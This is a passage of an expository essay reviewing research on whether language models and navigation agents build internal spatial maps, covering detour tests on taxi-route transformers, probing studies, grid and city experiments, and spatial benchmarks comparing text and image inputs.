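The detour test is more damaging, because a cognitive map is partly for coping with detours. As the model gave directions, the researchers replaced some of its turns with random legal ones that kept the destination reachable. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

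| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Perturbed | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns should affect roughly a third of trips. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour, of the kind taxi drivers routinely handle, was usually enough to make this model fail.

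By the same standard, the random-walk model has a map. When researchers replaced half of its turns, it still gave valid routes 97% of the time. Its score fell to 51% only when they replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. It seems odd to deny that a model has a map when it can recover from dozens of wrong turns, even if the map we draw from its answers looks absurd.

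### Othello and seating plans

The same contrast appears in Othello, a two-player game of placing discs on a 64-square board. Earlier researchers had trained one transformer on championship games and another on computer-generated games. Both usually predicted legal moves and scored about equally on the older tests. But on compression, which here means treating two openings alike when they lead to the same board, the championship model scored 0.00 and the other model 0.98. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other model.

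For both taxis and Othello, the model trained on purposeful travel or play did worse. Other researchers have tested this more directly with transformers trained on random walks in small grids.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. They then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether a further statement was still possible. GPT-4 was consistent in only 21% of cases. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 53%. These puzzles are only loosely spatial, but they show that a model can solve fully specified problems and still be inconsistent when the clues leave several arrangements open.

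### Losing one's place on a good map

A model can give wrong directions because its map is bad or because it has lost track of its position on a good map. Researchers can't tell which from its answers, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the hidden states of the random-walk taxi model. Their results are the best reply to Vafa and colleagues so far.

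The researchers found a distinct pattern in the hidden state for each intersection, and could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then changed the hidden state so that the taxi appeared to be at a different intersection, next to its destination. The model gave the correct next move from the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections and 0% without any change. The model therefore uses these patterns to choose its moves.

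The model also represents many of the streets. When the researchers inserted the pattern for one corner and gave the model a move, the pattern for the correct next corner grew the most for 77% of streets. A separate part of the hidden state encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to the model fitting patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, which makes the patterns overlap. The overlap is usually harmless, but trips in the map-drawing test were typically 32 moves long, while training trips started only nine moves from their destination. When the model has made many moves and is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The pattern for another intersection can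 then outweigh it, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there.

Their account also changes the meaning of the compression score, which seems to measure largely how hard the rest of the trip is. The hidden states encoded the correct corner after both routes in all 146 pairs they checked, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

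I think this shows that the random-walk model has a good map, but it doesn't show that all the model's failures come from losing its place. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct corner after every move, success on the hardest detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The model still failed more than a quarter of the detour trips, even with constant help tracking its location.

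Their results for the other two models support the sceptics. They could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on perturbed routes. (Vafa and colleagues' probe was right over 90% of the time, but that figure is an average over rides, so busy intersections may have counted for more.) Both models apparently represented the direction of the destination but had learned little about the streets in between, which would explain why they did so well until something forced them off their usual routes.

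Some of the random-walk model's incoherence was also due to too little training. Vafa and colleagues trained it on a single pass through the data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer on six passes through the same random walks. Its compression score was 0.65, and when three-quarters of the turns were replaced at random, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original study.

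They then added a second training task, in which a small helper network had to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next move. This task is close to the path integration equation. Compression rose to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under detours rose to 95%. There is some evidence that changing the training also helps models trained on shortest routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens ahead made such a model more robust to detours, though the test replaced only 1% of turns.

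### How wrong a map can be

Another reply is that a map with mistakes is still a map, and that people's maps are distorted too. In the virtual hedge maze, volunteers' sense of direction was so poor that a map drawn from it would also contain impossible paths, yet they did about as well when paths were blocked as when they were open.

So an impossible drawing doesn't rule out a cognitive map. False connections are more serious than wrong angles, because a navigator can't follow a route that uses one. How serious they are depends on how many there are and whether the navigator can recover after running into one.

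Of the three models, this reply works only for the random-walk model. People with distorted maps can usually find a way around a closed path, but the model trained on shortest routes almost never could.

### Early tests on general-purpose models

The taxi models learned one city from millions of routes, but a general-purpose language model more often has to work out an unfamiliar layout from a description in its prompt. In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested eight models on this task by adapting experiments on human navigation and planning (*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*).

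In one task, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which contains $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which contains $50. The model should choose room 2. The prompt then changes the layout so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Room 1 now leads to the $50, so a model that relies only on the earlier link between room 2 and the larger reward will choose the wrong room.

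Across all the layouts, GPT-4 averaged 0.60 out of 1 on changes like this one. It scored 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 for two steps and 0.55 for three. It did worst on layouts made of densely connected clusters. When asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at the most predictable setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others.

The models could often list which rooms were connected, but their plans went round in circles or used connections that didn't exist. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans contained an invented connection. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't turn a list of connections into a usable map. They didn't give people the same written problems, so we don't know how hard people would find them without pen and paper. GPT-4 is also old now, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

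### The same maze in two formats

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on mazes of 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 squares, with 50 mazes of each size. They described each maze in text, either as a list of connected squares or as a grid of characters with symbols for walls and open paths. A model that builds the same map from either description should do about equally well on both.

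When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the smallest mazes from lists but only 34% from grids. On the 7 by 7 mazes, it solved 80% from lists and 16% from grids. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat showed similar gaps, but GPT-5-mini did about equally badly on both formats, solving 30% of the smallest mazes from lists and 32% from grids.

On the smallest mazes, telling Gemini to reason step by step helped a great deal with lists but not at all with grids. Without that instruction, it solved 8% of the mazes from lists and 34% from grids. One explanation is that a list already states which squares are connected, so the model can search the maze in writing, one connection at a time. With a grid, it first has to work out which squares are neighbours from the positions of characters in the text. The models' trouble with grids may therefore come more from reading the grid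 than from lacking a map. Asking them to convert each grid into a list before solving it would help to separate these two causes.

The scoring may also have made the models look worse than they were. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched their reference path, although some mazes had several workable routes.

They also tested whether the models reused earlier results. In one test, the last of four questions about distances repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini redid the whole calculation, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often referred to its earlier answer. In another test, three of the four models answered three questions about the same maze as if they were unrelated, and Gemini only occasionally mentioned earlier results.

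This is weak evidence against a map. The models could have repeated a calculation to check it. In the test with three questions, neither distance needed for the last question was the answer to an earlier one, so the models had little to reuse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only answers, and that the models might have an internal representation of the maze that they don't use consistently. The models were mostly small and cheap, so the results are little guide to how the best current ones work.

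### The strongest models of late 2026

Newer models do much better on some spatial tasks but still do badly on others. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) found that, in a few runs on one type of maze in July 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. In September, *MindTopo* (2026) tested models on problems about properties such as order, enclosure and knots. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 60% on reasoning and 50% on planning. In a separate comparison of 11 models and people, the best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 73% on reasoning and 60% on planning, while people scored 97% and almost 100%.

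The October results from *Mine Odyssey* (2026) are closer to ordinary navigation. Models carried out 180 spatial tasks in Minecraft reconstructions of real places. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 85.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 73.9%, but the best model with downloadable weights succeeded on 23.9%. The remaining difficulties included finding connections that the player could pass through and recovering from routes that didn't work. We would expect a navigator with a poor graph of its surroundings to have these problems, though poor planning could also cause them.

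Models can also score poorly on navigation tasks for reasons that have little to do with maps. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 50 interactive mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved seven. Route length explained less than 2% of the variation in the models' progress, although longer routes should have been much harder if the models were losing track of where they were. Switches and gates caused far more trouble, because the models treated unfamiliar objects as if they worked like familiar ones.

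Success is just as hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with a camera in its head. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. But only one of the ten tasks mainly tested navigation, and every model reached the goal in every episode of it. The differences between models came from tasks like playing chess, pouring water and loading a dishwasher.

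Even the perfect navigation score doesn't show that the models have a map. The robot could see where it was going, so it may have steered around obstacles as they appeared, much as the sighted agents in simulated houses seem to do. Each model also had five practice episodes per task and kept the notes and code it wrote. The scored episodes used new rooms and layouts, so the models can't have memorised a route, but they could have reused a general program for walking to a goal.

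A model may also keep its map in written notes, which makes it harder to tell whether the network has an internal one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model playing unfamiliar games and writing itself compact notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. A model that navigates with such notes is using a map, but at least part of that map is in the text rather than in the network.

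A more informative test would have the robot walk through several rooms, then block the way it came and ask it to return to a place it can no longer see. If it found another route faster than a robot that hadn't seen those rooms, it must have learned something about the layout. Repeating the test without the notes would show how much of that knowledge was stored in them.

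## Whether exploring or heading for a goal decides if a map forms

The taxi model trained on random walks learned a usable map of Manhattan, while the models trained on purposeful routes learned little about most intersections. Longer training doesn't explain the random-walk model's advantage, since Beckmann and colleagues report that the perturbed-route model processed about 1.8 times as many tokens, counting repeated passes through its data. Heading for a goal may sometimes teach a network only habits rather than the layout of a place, but the blind agents seem to have formed maps even though every trip they made had a goal.

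### Written walks through small grids

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of training on a much smaller scale. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers, on written walks through grids of 4 by 4 squares. A training sequence looks like this:

ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH ab

Each pair of letters names a square. The names change at random between sequences, so the model can't memorise which square is next to "ab" and has to work out the layout from the walk so far. In this example the walk goes once around a small loop, so a model that tracks its position can predict that the last square is "ab" again.

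One model, the walk model, learned to predict every step of random walks 120 steps long. A second, the route model, read a walk that visited all 16 squares exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to write the shortest route between them. The researchers then made a third model by training the route model further, using random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of walks that covered every square.

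The walk model worked well on grids larger than any it had trained on. On 5 by 5 grids, 98.3% of its predicted steps were valid. When the researchers supplied the direction, it always named the right square, so its few errors came from choosing a direction.

A model could score well on this test without a map by always going back the way it came, since that step is always legal and the name of the square is already in the text. The walk model relied on this trick early in a walk. After two or three steps, it strongly favoured reversing and was 100% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then recovered to more than 96% beyond 30 steps, when it had almost no preference for reversing. Baumgartner and colleagues think the dip marks a switch from the trick to a map. A simpler explanation could be that many squares are still unvisited after 11 steps, so their names haven't appeared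 in the text.

### Coordinates and erased directions

A linear probe could predict a square's coordinates from the walk model's hidden states, with R² rising from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. On a 4 by 4 grid, that final R² means a typical error of roughly 0.3 squares, usually small enough to identify the right square. The probe's east-west and north-south directions were almost exactly perpendicular in the hidden state, as they would be if the model stored two separate coordinates.

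The last two layers grouped the squares by the moves they allow, separating corners, edges and central squares. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the random-walk taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. Such a grouping helps predict a legal move but discards information about where the square is.

Baumgartner and colleagues tested at which layer the model stops depending on the record of its movements. They gave it walks that return to their starting square and asked it to name that square. Just before a chosen layer, they set the hidden states of all the direction words except the last to zero. With loops of four to 12 steps, the model almost always failed when they did this in the early layers, and always succeeded when they did it at layer 8 or later. By then it had evidently copied the necessary information from the direction words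 to other parts of the text.

This fits a map that is complete by layer 8, but the hidden state at the last word might already contain the answer by then, in which case the model would need neither the directions nor a map. A more convincing test would be to edit the coordinates themselves, as researchers did with the taxi model, and check whether the walk model continues from the new square.

### The route models and what else differed

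The route model found every shortest route when given the kind of walk it trained on. On 5 by 5 grids, it found only 3.6% of routes from one edge to the opposite edge. These routes require four consecutive steps in one direction, and a 4 by 4 grid has room for only three. Its hidden states also barely distinguished squares that mirror each other across the middle of the grid, which suggests it had found a shortcut specific to its training walks.

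The extra training on random walks greatly improved the fine-tuned model, which found 78% of the edge-to-edge routes and 42% of routes on 5 by 5 grids overall. But it seemed to use the same method as before. When the researchers erased direction words, both route models improved only gradually from layer to layer and depended on those words throughout the network. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that both models keep adding up movements along the walk and never build a stable map to consult.

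The comparison can't show that exploring made the difference, because the models' training differed in several other ways.

| | Walk model | Route model | Fine-tuned route model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in the text | 120 random steps | All 16 squares, once each | 10 to 50 random steps |
| What training scored | Every step of the walk | Only the route | Only the route |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 12 | 12, then 20 more |
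| Direction words needed | Until layer 8 | In every layer | In every layer |

The length of the walks may explain part of the route model's failure. The walk model predicted every step, so it was trained on all lengths up to 120. The route model was trained only on walks of 16 squares and scored 0% with other lengths. A walk that covers a 5 by 5 grid has 25 squares, so the length of the text may have caused errors as well as the size of the grid. The fine-tuned model was trained on varied lengths and did far better on the same routes.

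The difference in scoring may matter more. Shortest routes on these grids average only about four squares, so the route model was scored on roughly 50 million steps, while the walk model was scored on about 240 million. The fine-tuned model was given random walks as input but was never trained to predict them. Its method didn't change, but this may show only that reading random walks isn't enough to produce a map in a model that has already learned to plan. Training the model to predict them might still produce one.

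The erasure test also had the walk model name a single square, while the route models had to write a whole route. Researchers could separate these possibilities by training a route model to predict both the walk and the route, and a walk model scored on only the last four squares of each walk. If the scoring makes the difference, the route model should develop the readable map and the walk model should lose it.

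### A city learned from sentences

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, used the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They invented a city 100 kilometres square, with roads every kilometre and 1,024 places, and taught it to the model in two stages.

The sentences in the first stage gave the distance and compass bearing between two places, for example "The distance from p17 to p802 is 5,000 metres, and the bearing is 30 degrees". They never gave a place's coordinates. The model trained on 80% of the pairs and was tested on the rest. A pair and its reverse were always on the same side of this split, so the model couldn't answer by reversing a memorised sentence.

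On unseen pairs, the average error was 0.11% for distance and 0.79% for bearing. With only 40% of the pairs in training, the errors rose to 2.63% and 5.36%. The researchers also trained a nonlinear probe to predict a place's coordinates from the model's hidden state at its name. For places left out of the probe's training, its average error was 1.18 kilometres. For the model before it had learned about the city, the error was 39.19 kilometres, no better than the roughly 38 kilometres from always guessing the city's centre, so the probe could not have supplied the map by itself. A linear probe was off by about 5 kilometres.

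This is strong evidence that a language model can combine local descriptions into a metric map, but the model had unusually many descriptions to work with. One distance and bearing places a point relative to another, so 1,023 well-chosen sentences would determine the whole layout. The model trained on about 800 times as many pairs. Real text rarely describes a town so thoroughly, so it would be useful to know how few pairs a model needs to form a map.

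The first stage involved neither exploring nor heading for a goal, since these sentences don't describe anyone travelling. A network can evidently learn a layout without travel if it has to predict enough facts that depend on the layout.

### Routes through the same city

In the second stage, the model learned the fastest routes between places, written as instructions such as "go north on r5 for 2 km, then east on r3 for 10 km". Xia and colleagues chose 200 places and trained the model on routes between them and other places, but never on routes between any two of the 200. The model gave exactly the fastest route for 83.6% of trips between two of these places.

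They also tested 200 places that appeared in no training routes. The model never found the exact route between them, but its routes ended 10 kilometres from the destination on average. A model that skipped the first stage ended about 50 kilometres away. The distances and bearings therefore helped with a task the model had not originally learned them for, as a map should.

The model also formed a rough map when the researchers skipped the first stage and taught it only goal-directed routes. The probe located places with an average error of 11.29 kilometres, which counts against the idea that a network can't learn a layout from purposeful travel. But the instructions for these routes contain much more spatial information than the taxi routes, which were just lists of turns. The instructions give each distance in kilometres and name each road. Once the model knows the order of the roads, the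 names of the two that meet at a place determine its coordinates.

### Detours in the invented city

To test recovery from detours, Xia and colleagues took 10,000 trips that the model had completed correctly, changed the instruction for the fastest road on each route, and let the model continue from there.

| Change | Next road valid | Average distance from destination at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 km |
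| Different road | 12% | 27 km |
| Different distance | 59% | 20 km |
| Opposite direction | 44% | 56 km |

The model recovered better when the change took it to a spot where the training routes often turned, mostly junctions between fast roads and ordinary ones. Larger Qwen models found somewhat more of the fastest routes but recovered no better. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of the roads is fragmented and local.

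An imprecise estimate of position could produce the same failures. A probe tracked the model's position along a route with an average error of about 3 kilometres, but the roads are only 1 kilometre apart. If the model's own estimate is no more precise than the probe's, the model may identify roughly where it is but not which road it is on. Researchers could test this by giving the model its correct position after each detour. If it then chose valid roads, its map would be better than these results suggest.

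This experiment didn't include random walks, so it doesn't show that wandering would have helped. It does suggest that wandering might have helped because random walks visit ordinary junctions as well as popular ones. To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of having goals, researchers could add random wrong turns to the training routes and continue each with the fastest route from wherever the traveller ends up. The trips would still have goals, but they would cover far more of the city. If the model then handled detours well, the lack of coverage would be to blame rather than the goals.

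### Training only on the answers

Another experiment by Xia and colleagues bears on the scoring problem in the grid study. They repeated the first stage with questions and answers about distance and bearing, and scored the model only on the answers. The model did even better on unseen pairs, with errors of 0.003% for distance and 0.025% for bearing. But the probe's error rose from 1.18 to 23.10 kilometres, so it could no longer recover most of the map.

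So whether a probe finds a map can depend on which words are scored, even when the model's answers are excellent. The route models in the grid study were scored only on their routes, so they too may have had more of a map than the analysis could find.

The probe may also have been applied to the wrong layer. It used the last layer's output at the place's name, which a transformer uses only to predict the next word. When training doesn't score that prediction, it gives the model no incentive to put useful information there. Later words can retrieve information about the place only from earlier layers, so a fairer test would probe those layers and the hidden state just before the answer.

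### How a goal can make the layout unnecessary

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how goal-directed data could teach habits. It studies networks that predict what happens next from the current situation and an action. If everyone in the training data turns east at a certain corner, the network can ignore the action and learn that the street to the east always comes next. Its predictions will be right throughout training, but it will have learned nothing about what happens if someone turns north.

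In general, when the people or programs being observed choose action a in situation s with probability π(a | s), the chance that s is followed by s′ is

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

The left side describes what usually happens next, while P(s′ | s, a) describes what each action does, which is what a map needs. If one action is almost certain in a given situation, the two probabilities are nearly the same for that action, and the data contain little information about the others. On a random walk every legal move is common, so a network that ignores the move will often predict the wrong next state.

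One of their tasks involves moving between two rooms through a narrow passage. The researchers kept the situation fixed, substituted other actions, and measured how much the network's prediction changed. The prediction changed less in places where the training trips nearly always headed the same way. This is only an association, and a prediction that changes little isn't necessarily wrong.

In the same study, when Nam and colleagues gave networks the true position instead of images, goal-directed training still produced networks that could be used to plan for new goals that only required moving around. But planning got worse when the new goal required precise contact with objects. This may be relevant to the blind agents, which also receive their exact position at every step.

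### Why the blind agents formed maps anyway

The blind agents' training differed from that of the taxi and route models in at least three ways that could explain their maps.

**Unfamiliar houses.** The agents trained in hundreds of buildings, whereas the taxi models only had to handle Manhattan. Agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single house just memorised its routes.

Novelty can't be the full explanation, because the route models also got a new arrangement of names in every sequence. But the grid beneath the names was always the same open square, so they never had to learn where the walls were. The single-house agents may have stored a map in their weights instead of their memory. They could travel between many points, and nobody reported blocking a corridor to see whether they could find a way around.

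**Unseen obstacles.** A blind agent knows the direction of its goal but not what is in the way, so it has to remember walls it has bumped into or risk hitting them again. The route models had no walls to plan around. On an open grid, the distance and direction from start to goal determine which moves a shortest route needs, and the model can calculate both by adding up steps in the text, though it still has to find the names of the squares along the way. The weaker evidence for maps in agents with cameras also fits this explanation.

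The taxi and route models learned from finished routes, and the shortest of these contained no mistakes. The blind agents learned from their own attempts, which included dead ends, collisions and long loops. They therefore explored a good deal during training, even though they were rewarded for reaching a goal. They also practiced continuing after a mistake, which the detour tests require.

Learning by trial isn't enough by itself to form a map either, because the single-house agents learned that way too. It also doesn't necessarily produce an agent that explores for its own sake. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a language-model agent trained with rewards for household tasks. When told to explore a simulated bedroom for up to 50 steps, it looked around once and stopped. The blind agents probably explored because they couldn't reach their goals otherwise.

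Of the three factors, unfamiliar houses and unseen obstacles seem the most important, because there is evidence that changing either one weakens the map or removes it from the agent's memory. Nobody has yet changed only the third factor, the way the agents learn.

### A theorem about goals and models

There is also a mathematical argument that pursuing goals can require a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals with several stages, anyone who can observe its choices can work out what its actions do. When offered two goals that it can't pursue together, a competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, and an observer can use enough of these choices to work out the probabilities of its actions' outcomes.

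Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. If the agent's success rate is within a fraction δ of the best possible on all goals with up to n stages, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an action works half the time, an agent whose success rate on 51-stage goals is within 10% of the best possible would reveal that probability to within about 0.11. The bound gets tighter as the goals get longer. It doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, so an agent could meet the conditions by exploring, learning from perfect routes or some other method.

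The theorem makes it less surprising that goal-directed training can produce a map, but it doesn't explain the blind agents' maps. It assumes that an agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, and the blind agents can't see the walls. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are partly hidden. A bigger difficulty is that a blind agent has only one destination per trip, and the original bound is uninformative for goals with a single stage. The agents also forget loops and dead ends, which fits this limit.

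### Separating goals from perfect routes

Researchers could settle much of this by training blind agents in the same buildings in three ways. One group would learn by trial and error, as before. Another would copy perfect routes and never bump into a wall during training. A third would make its own mistakes while a teacher showed it the best next step from wherever it ended up.

All three groups would have goals, unfamiliar houses and unseen obstacles. If a decoder could draw good floor plans from the memories of the first and third groups but not the second, then forming a map would depend on experience of mistakes, and neither reward nor the absence of a goal would be necessary. If all three groups stored equally good plans, the difference between the blind agents and the taxi models would have to come from where they trained or what information they received.

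## What changes when a network reads about a place instead of sensing it

The blind agents and the taxi models also received different information. A blind agent got a measurement of its position after every step, while a taxi model got only words for turns. When a network reads about a place, part of the mapping is already done, because the writer has recognised the objects. But text leaves out much of what sight and movement provide, and a writer can state so many relationships outright that the network doesn't need a map.

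### One room in pictures and in words

Suppose a robot enters a room with a chair ahead of it and to the left. Its camera records a grid of coloured dots that doesn't mark where the chair ends and the wall begins. As the robot moves forward, the chair gets bigger in the image and shifts towards the edge, while more distant things shift less. If the robot also measures its own movement, it can calculate the chair's distance from the size of this shift.

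In text, the same view might be "chair, front-left, near". The writer has already picked out the chair and judged its direction and distance. But "near" covers a range of distances, so a small step forward may not change the description.

| | Camera and movement signals | Text | Effect of text on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | The network has to recognise them | Names | Easier to build |
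| The same object in two views | The network has to match them | The same name | Easier to build, if names are unique |
| Direction | Continuous | A few categories | Easier to combine, but less precise |
| Distance | Continuous | "Near" or "far", or nothing | Harder to make metric |
| Own movement | Every step changes the view | Only what the writer reports | Less need to track position, but also fewer ways to check it |
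| Relations between objects | The network has to infer them | Often stated | Less necessary |

If the text says that the lamp is north of the sofa, a model can answer a question about the two by finding that sentence. It needs something like a map only when the answer depends on several sentences, or on a viewpoint that the text doesn't describe. A description of a room also usually doesn't involve anyone moving through it. Path integration needs a movement at every step, so a model reading such a description has nothing to integrate until it has to work out how the room would look from another position.

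Coarse words can still determine an exact position. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes objects on a grid using five directions and six distances. "Front-left" means between 22.5 and 45 degrees to the left, and "mid" means more than two squares away but no more than four. A chair that is "front-left, mid" could therefore be in any of three squares. If the observer moves one square forward, a chair that was one square left and two ahead becomes "front-left, near". A chair that was two left and two ahead is now out of view, and one that was two left and three ahead is still "front-left, mid". A reader can therefore locate the chair after one step, but only by combining both descriptions with the movement between them.

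### The same rooms in both media

Zhang and colleagues used these descriptions to compare text with images of the same places. They generated 100 layouts, each with three connected rooms and 12 objects, and built every layout as a text world and a simulated 3D world. A model could turn, go to an object it could see, or look at the 90 degrees in front of it. In the text world it received the name, direction, distance and orientation of each visible object. In the 3D world it received a picture, and reference images to help it judge distances and recognise the front of each object.

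After exploring, the model answered nine types of question. For example, it had to give every object's coordinates or say what it would see from beside the lamp. In a separate condition, a simple program explored instead, turning through a full circle in each room, and the model received the views it collected. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| | Images, program explores | Images, model explores | Text, program explores | Text, model explores |
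|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 57.3 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| People | – | 96.4 | – | 86.7 |

When the same program did the exploring, both models scored about 26 points higher with text than with images. People did better with images, although only three were tested, on five scenes in each medium. When they could use instruments such as protractors and compasses, they scored 99.0 in both. The text evidently contained enough information, but people had trouble keeping it all in mind.

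The models may do better with text partly because they were trained on far more language than navigation through pictures. Some evidence suggests that adding images can even lower their performance. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% of spatial puzzles from text alone and 2.8% when it also received a picture of the puzzle. Missing information can't explain the drop, because the model still had the text.

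The gap was still there in November 2026. *SpatialToM* (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra on what several agents exploring the same space could know about it and about one another. The model scored 61.1% from video and 87.1% from a written record of the objects, camera positions and actions. This comparison is less controlled than the one with matching rooms, because the record included things that the video didn't show.

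### First-person views and overhead views

An earlier benchmark suggests that viewpoint can matter more than whether the input is images or text. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) showed models a walk through a simulated environment as first-person images, overhead images of the few metres around the walker, or the same overhead views as grids of text characters. The models then had to find a shortcut to the goal or pick the correct map of the environment from four options.

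| | First-person images | Overhead images | Overhead text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shortcut (SPL) | 6.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortcut (SPL) | 0.0 | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, correct map (%) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct map (%) | 27.5 | 30.0 | 51.7 |
| People, correct map (%) | 96.6 | 100 | 66.7 |

GPT-4o took much better shortcuts when it was given overhead images instead of first-person ones, but replacing the overhead images with text barely improved them further. An overhead image already shows the layout, as a map does, so the model doesn't have to work it out from perspective. Text did help the models choose the correct map, but their estimates of the direction from one landmark to another stayed close to chance in all three formats. These models are now more than two years old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

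Ramakrishnan and colleagues' text presents a place from above, whereas Zhang and colleagues' text describes what is in front of the observer. The large advantage of text in Zhang and colleagues' newer study therefore can't come from an overhead view. It must come from other information in the text, such as names and directions, or from the models' greater skill with language.

### Maps that models write on request

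Zhang and colleagues also asked the two models to write down a map after each step of their own exploration, giving the coordinates and facing direction of every object seen so far. They scored the final map and each model's account of each object when it first came into view.

| Score out of 100 | GPT-5.2, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
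| Final map overall | 32.2 | 80.0 | 52.1 | 81.4 |
| Facing, at first sight | 33.5 | 100 | 43.8 | 99.9 |
| Facing, final map | 20.2 | 91.0 | 32.2 | 92.5 |
| Position, at first sight | 72.4 | 86.8 | 68.5 | 88.2 |
| Position, final map | 42.0 | 75.1 | 62.5 | 75.5 |

Much of the difference between text and images is in recognition. The text stated which of four directions each object faced, but with images the models had to recognize the direction. When they first saw an object in an image, they were right only a little more often than the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

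Positions are more informative about mapping. With images, GPT-5.2's position score fell from 72.4 when it first saw an object to 42.0 in the final map. Zhang and colleagues think the score fell because the model overwrites correct entries with wrong ones as it explores. Each object missing from the map also lowers the final score, so incomplete exploration probably explains some of the fall. But the maps were unstable in text too. An object's position stayed at least as accurate from one step to the next in only about 68% of checks, compared with 56% and 62% for the two models with images.

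These written maps need not match the models' hidden states. A model might represent positions accurately but convert them badly into coordinates. It might also have no map until someone asks for one, and then build it from the descriptions still in its context.

Zhang and colleagues tried to check how the reports relate to the models' answers. Giving the models the true map raised accuracy to about 95%, but having them write their own map first made them slightly less accurate than when they answered directly. They conclude that the models' internal picture of the rooms is richer than what they write down. That is possible, but the models could also be answering from the individual observations without combining them into a map.

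When a model wrote a better map, it tended to answer better too. The correlation was 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini with text, and 0.57 and 0.65 with images. Squaring these figures shows that map quality accounts for between 17% and 42% of the variation in scores, so the written map is a useful clue but a poor substitute for looking inside the model. Researchers could do that with an open model from the same study, such as Qwen3-VL, by fitting a probe to its hidden states at each object's name. If the probe and the written map put the same chair in the same wrong place, the written map would probably reflect the model's internal representation.

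### Exploring for oneself

GPT-5.2's score dropped from 57.1 to 46.0 when it had to explore the image world for itself. It took 17 steps on average, compared with about nine for the program and about ten for people. The other models took between 14 and 20 steps. GPT-5.2 tended to go straight to any new door it saw, leaving the current room half explored. Gemini usually looked around a room before moving on, and its score dropped by only about three points.

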